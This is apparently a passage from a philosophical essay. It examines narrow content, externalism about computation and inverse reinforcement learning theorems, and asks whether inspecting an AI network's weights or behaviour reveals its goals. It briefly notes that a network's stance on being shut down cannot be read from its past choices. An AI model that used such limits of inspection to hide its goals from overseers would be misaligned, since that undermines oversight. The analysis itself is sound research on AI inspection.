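The most sustained attack on narrow content is *Narrow Content*, a 2018 book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. They accept that duplicates can share a content, but point out in *Précis of narrow content* (2020) that this is too easy, because we could assign the same content to every thought that anyone has ever had. They ask whether any narrow content is useful. They think it should at least determine whether a thought is true once we add the circumstances in which the thought occurs.

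The argument then requires the circumstances to include more and more. Varnsen and Twin Varnsen sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", but only Varnsen is right, so the circumstances must include who is thinking as well as facts about the world. Loop Lady's inner life repeats endlessly, and a thought that is true in one cycle can be false in another, so the circumstances must also include the time. Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain and thinks "Kit is human" in both halves at once. The left half's thought is about a person on his left, and the right half's is about a wax figure on his right. The two thoughts match internally and have the same thinker and time, but only one is true.

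Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use further cases to argue that adding the location doesn't help either. They allow that counting the thought itself among the circumstances would work. But then we could go back to giving every thought the same content and let the circumstances account for all the differences, so content would explain nothing.

Engineers could build a symmetrical robot like the imaginary Mirror Man by running the same network twice, once for each arm. If the cameras on both sides deliver the same image, both halves enter the state for "pick up that cup", even though the left arm is reaching for a cup and the right arm for a wax model of one. The two states share a narrow content, but different outcomes would satisfy them.

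Anandi Hattiangadi replies that Mirror Man's two halves are in effect two thinkers. That seems right for the robot, which has two controllers, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that this reply doesn't cover. Chalmers and Ethan Jerzak suggest that mirror-image halves aren't exactly alike. This may help with brains, but the robot's halves run the same file, so their numbers are identical. In a 2020 review, Jerzak still calls the case a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none of them refutes internalism, while Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks that a more traditional framework would make the argument against internalism even stronger.

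Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the examples depend on indexical thoughts (those we express with words like "I") and so are irrelevant to whether other thoughts have narrow content. This is a fair defence of narrow content for "water", but it is less useful for the goals of AI agents, which are often about *this* user or *that* file.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, argue that the objections in Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* do not apply to internalism, the view that a thinker's internal state determines what the thinker represents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne mostly count only general features as internal, such as the pattern in which neurons fire. Bourget and Mendelovici also count particular things, such as a specific firing of a specific neuron. Mirror Man's two thoughts are different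 events inside his head, so on this view they can have different contents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call this position quasi-internalism and suspect that it is too permissive to be interesting.

This argument may be a good defence of internalism about minds, but it would not help someone who inspects networks. Two copies of a file are two particular things, so on this view they could have different goals even if every number in them is the same. The goals would still be internal in a sense, but examining the file once before release would not reveal them.

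### Whether safety needs more than the function

Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, accepts that content is wide and argues we can do without narrow content. On this view, the internals fix a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. For example, part of the visual system uses the difference between the two eyes' images to calculate how far away things are. In a world where light travelled along bent paths, the same device would do the same calculation, but the result would not be a distance. We might not be able to say what it represented there, if anything, but we could still predict its outputs. Egan thinks we need wide content to explain why the calculation amounts to *seeing* in our world.

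An inspector could take the same approach and ignore goals. The network's policy is a function of this kind, and together with an accurate description of the surroundings it determines what will happen, apart from any random draws. If we know the controller's rule and that its heater works in reverse, we can predict that a room at 10 °C will freeze. The prediction is the same whether the controller wants 20 °C and is failing or wants to get away from it.

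The policy of a large network is far too big to examine case by case. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Knowing a network's goal lets us predict how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried. Similarly, someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can expect it to take an undefended queen in a new position. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict better than a list of goals and beliefs, but argues that people may not be able to understand it, and that it can miss generalisations and the system's reasons for acting. So the function may be enough in principle, but in practice inspectors will need something like goals to summarise it.

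Safety requirements also involve wide content. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, considers a person's wish that other people actually be happy, not just look happy to that person. The wish is about the real world, but it uses concepts from the person's own model of the world, and it is hard to say what those concepts point to. Similarly, a rule that a robot must not injure anyone is about people, not pixel values, so an inspector checking whether the robot follows it has to look at the interface as well as the weights.

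Egan's approach also assumes that a device's surroundings don't affect which function it computes. Some philosophers hold instead that even a system's computations depend partly on its environment.

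## Evidence from neuroscience that computation depends on the environment

Even a very simple electronic device poses a problem for the view that a network's internals determine which computation it runs. An internalist who gives up on narrow content can still hold this view, while accepting that the surroundings might determine whether the network's goal is about H₂O or XYZ.

### AND or OR

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Voltages between 0.2 and 0.7 volts count as low, and those between 1.0 and 1.5 volts count as high. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

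| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0, because in the second case the output is 1 whenever at least one input is. In a machine that starts only when two people turn their keys, where a turned key gives a high voltage, the gate is naturally an AND gate. In a fire alarm whose detectors drop to a low voltage when there is smoke, the same gate sets off the alarm if either detector finds smoke, so it is naturally an OR gate.

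Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes. A NOT gate is an exception, because it computes the same function when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. Any circuit built only from components with this property is also an exception.

Dewhurst's internalist reply is that the voltages themselves determine the computation. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. A better reply is to ignore the voltages and keep the pattern: the output is in one of its two states only when both inputs are in that state. The internals fix this pattern. It is less informative than "AND" or "OR", as Fresco and colleagues say of a similar proposal, but it predicts the output equally well. It omits only what the two states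 stand for, and an internalist who now claims only that internals fix computation has already conceded that they don't fix this.

### A war and a chess game

In 1978 Fodor made a related point about whole programs. A program that simulates a war and one that simulates a chess game could have the same machine code, so computers running them would go through exactly the same steps. The programs would differ only in what their symbols stood for.

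An internalist can say that both computers perform the same computation, even though it is about a different subject in each. Harbecke and Shagrir disagree in *The role of the environment in computational explanations*, where they hold that context helps determine which computation a system performs. The dispute seems to be partly about how to count computations, since both sides agree about what happens inside the machines.

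Trained networks may also be less likely than ordinary programs to fit two different subject matters. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points out that a basic network doesn't apply one general principle to all its inputs. It learns many separate responses, so knowing the right response to pictures of trains is little help in finding the right response to pictures of cherries. To fit the same network, a second subject matter would have to match each of these responses separately.

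### How monkeys gained a colour

Richmond (2024) raises a more basic problem for the internalist in *Computational Externalism*. A brain contains far more causal detail than any explanation needs, so neuroscientists use simplified diagrams that keep only the parts and connections that matter. Such a diagram captures what Richmond calls the brain's *computational structure*. Richmond argues that the environment helps determine what belongs in that structure.

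In an imaginary eye, light of about 400 nanometres excites cell A, and infrared light of about 900 nanometres excites cell B. An output cell fires if A/2 − B is greater than 0. But the cornea blocks all infrared, so B is always 0 and the output depends only on A. It would be natural to leave B out of a diagram of the circuit.

Suppose a mutation then makes the cornea transparent to infrared. A scene that contains both kinds of light used to produce A = 1 and B = 0, so the output cell fired. Now the same scene produces A = 1 and B = 1, the total is −½, and the cell does not fire. The diagram now has to include B, although nothing behind the cornea has changed.

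An internalist can say that the output cell was computing A/2 − B all along. Richmond also supports the argument with a real case that has the same structure as the invented eye.

People have three-colour vision, meaning they can match any colour they see with a mixture of at most three lights. Their retinas contain three kinds of cone cell, S, M and L, which respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Circuits behind the cones compare their signals, for example by computing L − M. Our distant ancestors had only two kinds of cone and two-colour vision. Then, probably, a duplication left the X chromosome with two copies of the gene for the M cones' light-sensitive protein, and a mutation turned one copy into the gene for the L cones' protein. Most New World monkeys still have only one such gene on each X chromosome, but it comes in several versions, and only females that inherit two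 different versions have three-colour vision.

Experimenters have repeated this step. In 2007 Jacobs and colleagues reported that they had given mice the gene for an extra kind of cone, and that females with both versions of the gene could distinguish colours that other mice could not. A few critics think these mice were responding to texture or brightness. In 2009 Mancuso and colleagues reported injecting the retinas of adult male squirrel monkeys with a virus that carried the missing gene. The monkeys gained three-colour vision about as soon as enough of their cones were using the gene. Most researchers think this was too fast for the early circuits to have rewired, and the monkeys were long past the age at which brains change most easily. Neitz and Neitz concluded that "no rewiring or new circuitry" was involved. Richmond accepts that the evidence isn't conclusive, but adds that many women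 have four or five kinds of cone without any clear sign of four-colour vision. If brains could rewire themselves to use a third kind of cone, it is hard to see why they wouldn't do the same for a fourth.

A simplified example shows how old wiring can do something new. Suppose a cell takes the signal from one cone and subtracts the average signal from the six cones around it. If all seven are M cones, an evenly lit patch gives M − M = 0 whatever its colour, so the cell responds only to differences in brightness across the patch. Now suppose the central cone and three of the others become L cones. An evenly lit patch then gives:

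L − (½L + ½M) = ½(L − M)

The cell now responds to colour, although its connections are the same. Chang and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which such cells originally helped with seeing shapes and began to compute L − M when the new cones arrived. Neitz and Neitz suggest instead that the cells were already comparing M with S, and that the new cones split this computation into two, M − (S + L) and L − (S + M). Both groups say that the relevant wiring stayed the same, but describe the circuits as computing something new.

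### Looking for the difference inside

The injection changes the monkey's retina, so the monkey is not a duplicate of itself before and after. An internalist can therefore try to explain the new computation by the change in the retina. But not every change in a retina produces a new computation, so the internalist has to say what is special about this one without mentioning the environment. Richmond considers several attempts to do this.

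| Proposed internal difference | Richmond's objection |
|---|---|
| There is a new kind of cone | It might respond to almost the same light as an old kind, or serve only the circuits that track day and night |
| The new kind has its own sensitivity and feeds the colour circuits | This is true of the extra cones that many women have, and these women seem to perform the usual computations |
| The detailed wiring is different | Wiring varies randomly, so every animal would have its own computational structure |
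| The monkey now has three-colour vision | The definition of three-colour vision mentions lights outside the animal |
| The cells have new patterns of activity | Closing one's eyes also changes these patterns, but not the computational structure |

The objection in the second row is the weakest, because an internalist could require the new cone's sensitivity to differ from the others by a certain amount, which is a fact about the cones. Richmond allows that somebody might find an adequate internal difference, and claims only that the prospects look poor.

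An internalist can also deny that the computation changed. In the seven-cone example, the cell subtracts the average of the surrounding cones from the centre cone both before and after the monkey gains L cones. Richmond replies that the monkey would then have been computing L − M before it had any L cones, and that no research on two-colour vision describes it this way. This is a fair point about how scientists talk, but "centre minus surroundings" is also a reasonable description, and it fits both cases. Which description is better seems to depend on whether we want to explain how a cell combines its inputs or how a monkey tells ripe fruit from leaves.

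The case is a bigger problem for internalists about networks. If only the architecture and weights count as internal, the retina corresponds to a camera, which is part of the interface. The circuits behind the retina are then the same before and after in every respect that matters, but their surroundings differ. Anyone who accepts that these circuits compute something new must also accept that a new camera could change what a network computes.

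### One environment or all of them

Richmond distinguishes two versions of externalism about computation. On *narrow externalism*, which is unrelated to narrow content, a system's computational structure depends partly on its current environment. On *broad externalism*, it depends on every environment the system might occupy, or at least on every one that interests scientists.

Suppose the imaginary eye, with its transparent cornea, spends the morning under lamps that give off no infrared and the afternoon in sunlight. On narrow externalism, B is part of the eye's computational structure only in the afternoon. On broad externalism, the relevant environments include both the lamps and the sunlight wherever the eye is, so B is part of the structure all day.

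On the broad version, all duplicates therefore have the same computational structure, as internalists claim. Yet B belongs in the diagram only because some of the relevant environments contain infrared light, and nobody could explain B's inclusion by describing the eye alone. Richmond concludes that comparing duplicates is the wrong test, and counts a view as externalist if its explanation of the structure has to refer to the environment. Richmond also finds the broad version more plausible, because neuroscientists want one theory that predicts a cell's response to any stimulus, not a new theory for each.

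The broad version needs a list of relevant environments. If the list included every possible environment, the structure would again depend only on the internals, because there would be no environments to choose between. If the list is shorter, adding an environment can change the computational structure of every copy of the machine at once, including copies that will never enter that environment. This is odd if computational structure is a property the machine simply has, but less odd if it is a summary of what we want to explain about the machine.

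### Weights as a wiring map

A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons and connections in a brain. Biologists have a detailed one for the worm *C. elegans*, but they can learn little from it about why the worm behaves as it does. Richmond thinks externalism explains this, since computational structure "just ain't in the connectome", and draws the same conclusion about AI. We can read every weight in a network without understanding it, because the weights are only its connectome. To find its computational structure, researchers also have to study the data from its training, tests and deployment. They can't conclude that a language model uses a world model (an internal stand-in for how its environment behaves) just by examining its vectors, because the supposed world model must also have the right connection to the model's tasks.

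The worm is weak evidence that computation depends on the environment because, as Richmond notes, connectomes often omit the strength of connections, and they omit chemical signals that spread outside those connections. A file of a neural network's weights has no such gaps, but it may contain billions of numbers, and that alone could explain why people find it hard to understand.

The point about data is stronger. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements a computation when the computation is an accurate, simplified model of the system's causes and effects. To test such a model of the imaginary eye, we would have to choose scenes. If none contained infrared, "the output depends on A" and "the output depends on A/2 − B" would fit equally well. The weights show that B is connected, but whether a simplified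 model can ignore B depends on the inputs the model has to cover.

### Egan's internalism about computation

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan argues that a device computes the same mathematical function even when its surroundings inside the body also change. A filter in David Marr's theory of vision smooths the image on the retina and measures how sharply the brightness changes from point to point. Egan holds that the filter would compute the same function even if it were part of a system for hearing. Similarly, a brain may work out how to move a hand to a cup by subtracting one vector from another, as a sailor does to plot a course to buried treasure.

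Egan holds that the scientific theory proper describes the function, the steps that compute it and the structures that carry out those steps. It also includes facts about the normal environment, such as which outside conditions usually go with which internal states. Saying that one of these states *represents* an edge adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to what we wanted to know. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* explains that one use of a gloss is to let us call some runs of a mechanism accurate and others mistaken.

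Egan illustrates this with a device called Visua, whose states track the edges of objects. In a duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, the same states track shadows. Both devices help their owners see what is around them. An author who wants to sell one textbook on both planets writes that the states represent "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, but readers find the book harder to use. Egan concludes that we choose contents partly for convenience, while the same mathematics applies on both planets.

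Richmond and Egan both think that we need facts about the environment to explain why a mechanism succeeds, but Richmond thinks that these facts also help determine what the mechanism computes.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists can't identify the relevant neural structures without first assigning them content, because they search for signals that correlate with things such as a cue or a movement. Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that correlating with something isn't enough to give a signal content, and that a guess about content can help someone discover a structure without being essential to that structure. This seems right, and it reflects the general difference between how we discover a fact and what makes it true.

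Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that Egan assumes what is in dispute. The same instrument can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where someone puts it. If a state's kind depends partly on what the state is designed to represent, then a filter for seeing and a filter for hearing might be different kinds of thing, even if their mathematics is identical.

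### Cells that respond to faces

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's standards for what belongs in a theory and argues that content sometimes meets them. The argument relies on a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of face-responsive cells in macaque brains. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell has its own 50 numbers. It multiplies each one by the face's corresponding number and adds the results, an operation called a dot product.

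If only two numbers describe a face, it might have a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 1. A cell with the numbers (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, and a cell with the numbers (0, 1) gives 1. Both cells compute a dot product, but the first responds to shape and the second to appearance. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguish the two types of cell by what they represent, since both types compute the same mathematical function.

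Egan could reply that multiplying by (1, 0) and multiplying by (0, 1) are different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that a cell's response to a certain aspect of faces explains why it has the numbers it has, and that nothing in mathematics does. This is a good reason to mention faces in the theory. But an internalist about content could accept the whole example, because the two cells contain different numbers and so are not duplicates with different contents.

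Heemskerk also disputes Egan's claim that content depends on what scientists find useful. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals can't distinguish any rate above 50. A researcher could use this neuron to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain could not. Heemskerk concludes that what a system can detect and use limits what its states represent, whatever researchers are interested in. By the same reasoning, a network would not represent a feature that a probe can accurately read from its activations if no later layer can use it. However, we find these limits by looking inside the system, so they narrow the possible contents without showing that the environment determines which one is correct.

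### From computations to goals

The colour-vision case is about which parts of a system do the computing, and it does not transfer directly to goals. A monkey that gains three-colour vision can find ripe fruit more easily, but there is no reason to think it wants anything new. On Richmond's account, its computations changed while its goals stayed the same. The reverse can also happen. Two controllers with the rule u = 0.5(20 − x) can go through identical numbers even though different temperatures would meet their goals.

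The case weakens an argument internalists might make, that the weights fix the goal because they fix the computation and the computation fixes the goal. If Richmond is right, the weights fix the computation only given a list of relevant environments. If Egan is right, the weights do fix the computation, but the computation doesn't fix the goal, because a mathematical function doesn't determine which outcome in the world would count as success.

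A version of the imaginary eye could arise in practice. Suppose a robot's camera has a filter that blocks infrared, and its network has an input like B that is always 0 during training. The simplest kind of training adjusts each weight in proportion to the activity on its input, so the weights on B keep their random starting values. If a customer then fits a camera without the filter, B begins to affect the robot's behaviour. An inspector who had the weights and the new camera's images could predict every movement, but might still not know whether B's influence was part of what the robot was trying to do or was interfering with it. A historical theorist would call it interference, because training never selected those weights. On a use-based theory, the answer would depend on whether the robot now corrected its course towards some new outcome.

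## Theorems on inferring goals across environments

Someone who can predict everything a network will do may still want to know what its goals are. Computer scientists study a precise version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone chooses a reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, we start with the policy and look for a reward function that explains it. Economists have worked on similar problems since the 1970s, using people's choices to estimate their preferences.

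The reward function is useful because it should carry over to new situations. If a council closes a road, a record of a delivery driver's usual turns no longer predicts the route, but someone who knows where the driver is going and how much the driver minds paying tolls can still predict it. However, many reward functions fit the same policy. One that gives every action the same score fits any policy, because the agent has nothing to gain by acting differently.

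### All the rewards that fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy. They assume that the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions at random, in addition to its reward. (The size of the bonus depends on the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are.) Such an agent favours better actions without always taking them, so the frequency of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. The formula is:

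f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, and the symbols have these meanings:

- f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- π(a|s) is the policy, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.
- λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness.
- γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
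- T(s′|s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.
- v(s) is the value of state s, the discounted total of rewards and bonuses that the agent can expect from there onwards.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for any choice of state values v, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and gives the states those values. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore leaves one free number for each state. The policy reflects only the sum of how much the agent enjoys an action and how much it likes where the action leads.

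The difficulty doesn't come from a poor estimation method. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometrics in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets.

The formula also includes the transition probabilities T, which describe the environment. A network's weights fix π but not what happens after the network acts. If we connect the same network to a different environment, the set of rewards that fit its policy changes.

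### One policy and two rooms

Suppose a trolley is always in one of two rooms, state 1 or state 2. From either room, its controller can choose action L, which takes the trolley to room 1, or action R, which takes it to room 2. The discount γ is 0.9 and the entropy weight λ is 1. In both rooms, the policy picks L with probability 0.9.

For now, assume that the reward depends only on which room the trolley is in. Then L and R must have the same reward in any given room, so the formula gives:

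ln 0.9 + v(s) − 0.9 v(1) = ln 0.1 + v(s) − 0.9 v(2)

v(1) − v(2) = (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 0.9 = ln 9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.44

The formula also implies that the two rooms' rewards differ by the same amount as their values, so the reward for room 1 is 2.44 higher. The controller appears to want the trolley in room 1.

Now suppose we swap the wires, so that L leads to room 2 and R to room 1, but keep the policy the same. Then v(1) and v(2) change places in the equation, and the reward for room 2 is 2.44 higher than for room 1, so the same policy implies the opposite preference. This resembles the thermostat with the reversed heater, except that here we can calculate how strong each preference is.

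If the reward can also depend on the action, many more preferences fit. Let d be the extra reward for being in room 1 instead of room 2. In the original wiring, the extra reward for choosing L instead of R must be ln 9 − 0.9d. In the swapped wiring, it must be ln 9 + 0.9d.

| Extra reward for room 1 | Extra reward for L, original wiring | Extra reward for L, swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.80 | 11.20 |
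| 2.44 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| −2.44 | 4.39 | 0 |
| −10 | 11.20 | −6.80 |

In the original wiring, the controllers described by the first and last rows would behave identically. The first places enough value on room 1 to outweigh its aversion to pressing L to get there, while the last places enough value on pressing L to outweigh its aversion to room 1.

On an interpretive theory, swapping the wires could change what the controller wants. But if a historical theory is right, a controller trained to reach room 1 still wants room 1 after the swap, so the calculation is only evidence about the goal and can mislead.

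### Watching in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify a reward function. Suppose we observe one agent in each environment, and both act optimally for the same reward function. If the environments differ in the right way, only one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour.

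The two wirings of the trolley differ in the way needed to identify the reward. An agent that wants room 1 chooses L with probability 0.9 in the original wiring and 0.1 in the swapped one. Only one of the rewards that fit the first policy also fits the second, and it favours room 1 by 2.44.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition on the two environments into an easy test. The test uses the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discounts, meaning the number of linearly independent columns. The reward is identifiable, up to a constant, exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. For the two wirings of the trolley the rank is 3, so they pass.

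Not every pair of environments passes, and some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that contain the same kinds of square in different layouts. Teaching a learner about the reward in one grid is enough for both. Even unlimited teaching in the other grid leaves several rewards possible, some of which lead to mistakes in the first.

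*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose the environments. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when y is on the way. The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is close and x is far enough away, it must like y, and the distances show roughly how much.

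If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, they need very few environments. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to one of those two states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state falls between the two extremes. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about twenty environments would be enough.

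Amin and Singh say this much control is unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. The most rewarding square was worth 10. Even the best method that used a single maze got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

Observing agents in more environments does not always help identify their goals. Rolland and colleagues consider variables that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. An agent that loves rain and one that doesn't care about it will make the same choices if neither can affect it. So when there is such a variable, observing any number of agents in any number of environments can't reveal the whole reward function. This doesn't matter for predicting behaviour unless the agent gains control over the variable. A more realistic example is a network that has never been able to affect whether its developers shut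 it down. We can't tell from its past choices how it would rank being shut down against staying on.

### When the weights stay the same

These positive results assume that the agent *re-optimises*, meaning that it acts as well as it can in each environment, given its reward. This is reasonable for a person who has had time to learn the new wiring, and for a network retrained in each environment, although retraining changes the weights. A network with frozen weights re-optimises only if it can detect the change and has learned how to respond.

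Suppose the trolley's controller is a frozen network that receives the current room as input but has no memory. After somebody swaps the wires, it still chooses L with probability 0.9 in both rooms. An observer who wrongly assumes that the controller has re-optimised will look for a reward that fits both wirings. The table's two columns agree only in the row with no preference between the rooms and an extra 2.20 for L. The observer will therefore conclude that the controller's goal is to choose L for its own sake, even if its engineer trained it to reach room 1.

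The same thing happens with any network whose policy does not change between environments. Setting every v(s) to zero removes T from the formula and leaves f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s). This reward fits the policy in every environment because it rewards the network for doing whatever it already does. So the observer will always find a reward that fits and will get no warning that the assumption was false. If the environments differ in the right way, λ ln π(a|s) will be the only reward that fits, up to a constant.

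That result gives both copies of the controller the same goal, a liking for L, wherever the wires lead, so an internalist might welcome it. But a liking for L describes only the controller's outputs, not their effects, so it adds nothing to a description of the policy. It also can't be the goal of a controller that would have chosen R if it had known about the swap.

A controller with memory that chooses L in room 1 and then sees room 2 might work out that somebody has swapped the wires and start choosing R. This would be good evidence that it wants room 1 and doesn't simply like L. Researchers run experiments of this kind by training agents in a game and then testing them in altered levels. By the same reasoning, a network that adapts well to new connections is better evidence for internalism than a thermostat is, because more of its copies will pursue the same outcome.

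However, some changes are impossible to detect. Suppose somebody swaps the wires and also swaps the camera feed, so that the controller sees room 1 when the trolley is in room 2 and vice versa. When the controller chooses L, the trolley goes to room 2 and the camera shows room 1, so everything looks the same to the controller as before. No amount of memory or intelligence would help it detect the change, and the trolley will spend most of its time in room 2.

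### A doctor with two possible world models

Knowing what an agent wants may not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that uses its world model to choose the decision with the best expected results. They call the system *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision there. An observer knows which results the system is aiming for and can see how its decisions turn out, but can't see the world model.

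In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, P and Q. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is recorded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. The AI then has to treat patients who are taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. The table lists the treatments that work for each type under two possible world models, first without the second drug and then with it.

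| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, model A | Works with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Q | Q | Q |
| 2 | 0 | Q | Neither | P |
| 3 | 0 | P | Q | P |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Q | P |

Both models are correct about patients who don't take the drug, so the AI could have learned either. But for patients who take the drug, model A predicts that Q will work for 80% and P for 20%, while model B predicts 40% for Q and 80% for P. An AI with model A will prescribe Q to these patients, and one with model B will prescribe P. The AI's behavior so far doesn't show which model it has.

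Bellot and colleagues' first theorem shows that a decision can be ruled out in a case like this if and only if some other decision does better even under the assumptions least favourable to that other decision. Here the data cover only types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, so the treatments could have any effect on the other 60% of patients.

To rule out P, we assume the worst about Q and the best about P. Q then works for 40% of patients and P for 20% + 60% = 80%. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is negative, so we can't rule out P. To rule out Q, we make the opposite assumptions. P then works for 20% and Q for 100%, so the difference is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which is also negative. So we can't rule out either decision.

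We would know more if the new situation had been common in training. If 95% of patients had already had a blood pressure of 1, the data would leave outcomes uncertain for only the other 5%, and a modest advantage for one treatment would be enough to decide between them. Grounding in several environments also narrows the range of possible world models. But if the AI learns that something has changed and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

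The calculation also assumes that the AI is aiming for the result its developers measured. It may instead have learned to aim for something that usually occurs with that result. If we know only that this substitute is present in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the two differences fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the substitute is related to recovery, both differences fall to −1 and we learn nothing from the data.

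This is a limit on what an observer can find out, and an internalist can accept it. Models A and B would make the AI act differently in the same situation, so the difference between them is presumably inside the AI. Two copies of the same file would have the same model. Bellot and colleagues say that their results concern what we can learn from behaviour, and that their world models needn't correspond to any particular mechanism inside the system.

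### From goals back to the environment

Planning uses an environment and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses an environment and a policy to find a goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) worked out the remaining case, finding the environment from an agent's policy and goals. They consider agents that take a goal as part of their input, as a chatbot takes an instruction. They prove that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment.

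The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a sticky button moves the trolley with probability 0.3 each time it is pressed, and we want to recover that number from the agent's policy. We ask the agent to do one of two things:

1. Start with action L, and then have at most k of the next ten presses work.
2. Start with action R, and then have more than k of them work.

The chance that at most two presses work is about 38%, and the chance that at most three work is about 65%. A competent agent will therefore start with R when k is 2 and with L when k is 3. We can learn that the probability of a press working is around 0.3 by finding where the agent switches, without pressing the button ourselves.

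Longer goals give better estimates. If p is the true probability, the error is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in any of the goals, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The method gives no information about agents that are good only at goals they can reach in one step, since they don't need to know where their actions lead in the longer run.

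This theorem gives internalists some support. The policy alone determines the estimate, and the estimate must be close to the truth wherever the agent is competent. So one policy can't be competent, from its first action, in two environments whose probabilities differ widely. The weights of a capable agent therefore rule out most of the environments it might be for, which makes precise something close to Dennett's point about more complex thermostats.

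They don't rule out all of them, because the proof assumes a given list of labelled states and actions, and both the goals and the recovered probabilities refer to the items on that list. The recovered model might show that action L leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.3, but not whether state 2 is a room, a water level or a bank balance. If two environments have the same probabilities under different labels, the same agent will be equally competent in both, and the method will recover the same table of numbers. The household robots on Earth and Twin Earth are an example.

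*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent has to know the real probabilities to choose well, though it can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Whether a capable agent must have a model of the world therefore depends partly on whether the goals we give it are about the world.

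### What access to the weights would add

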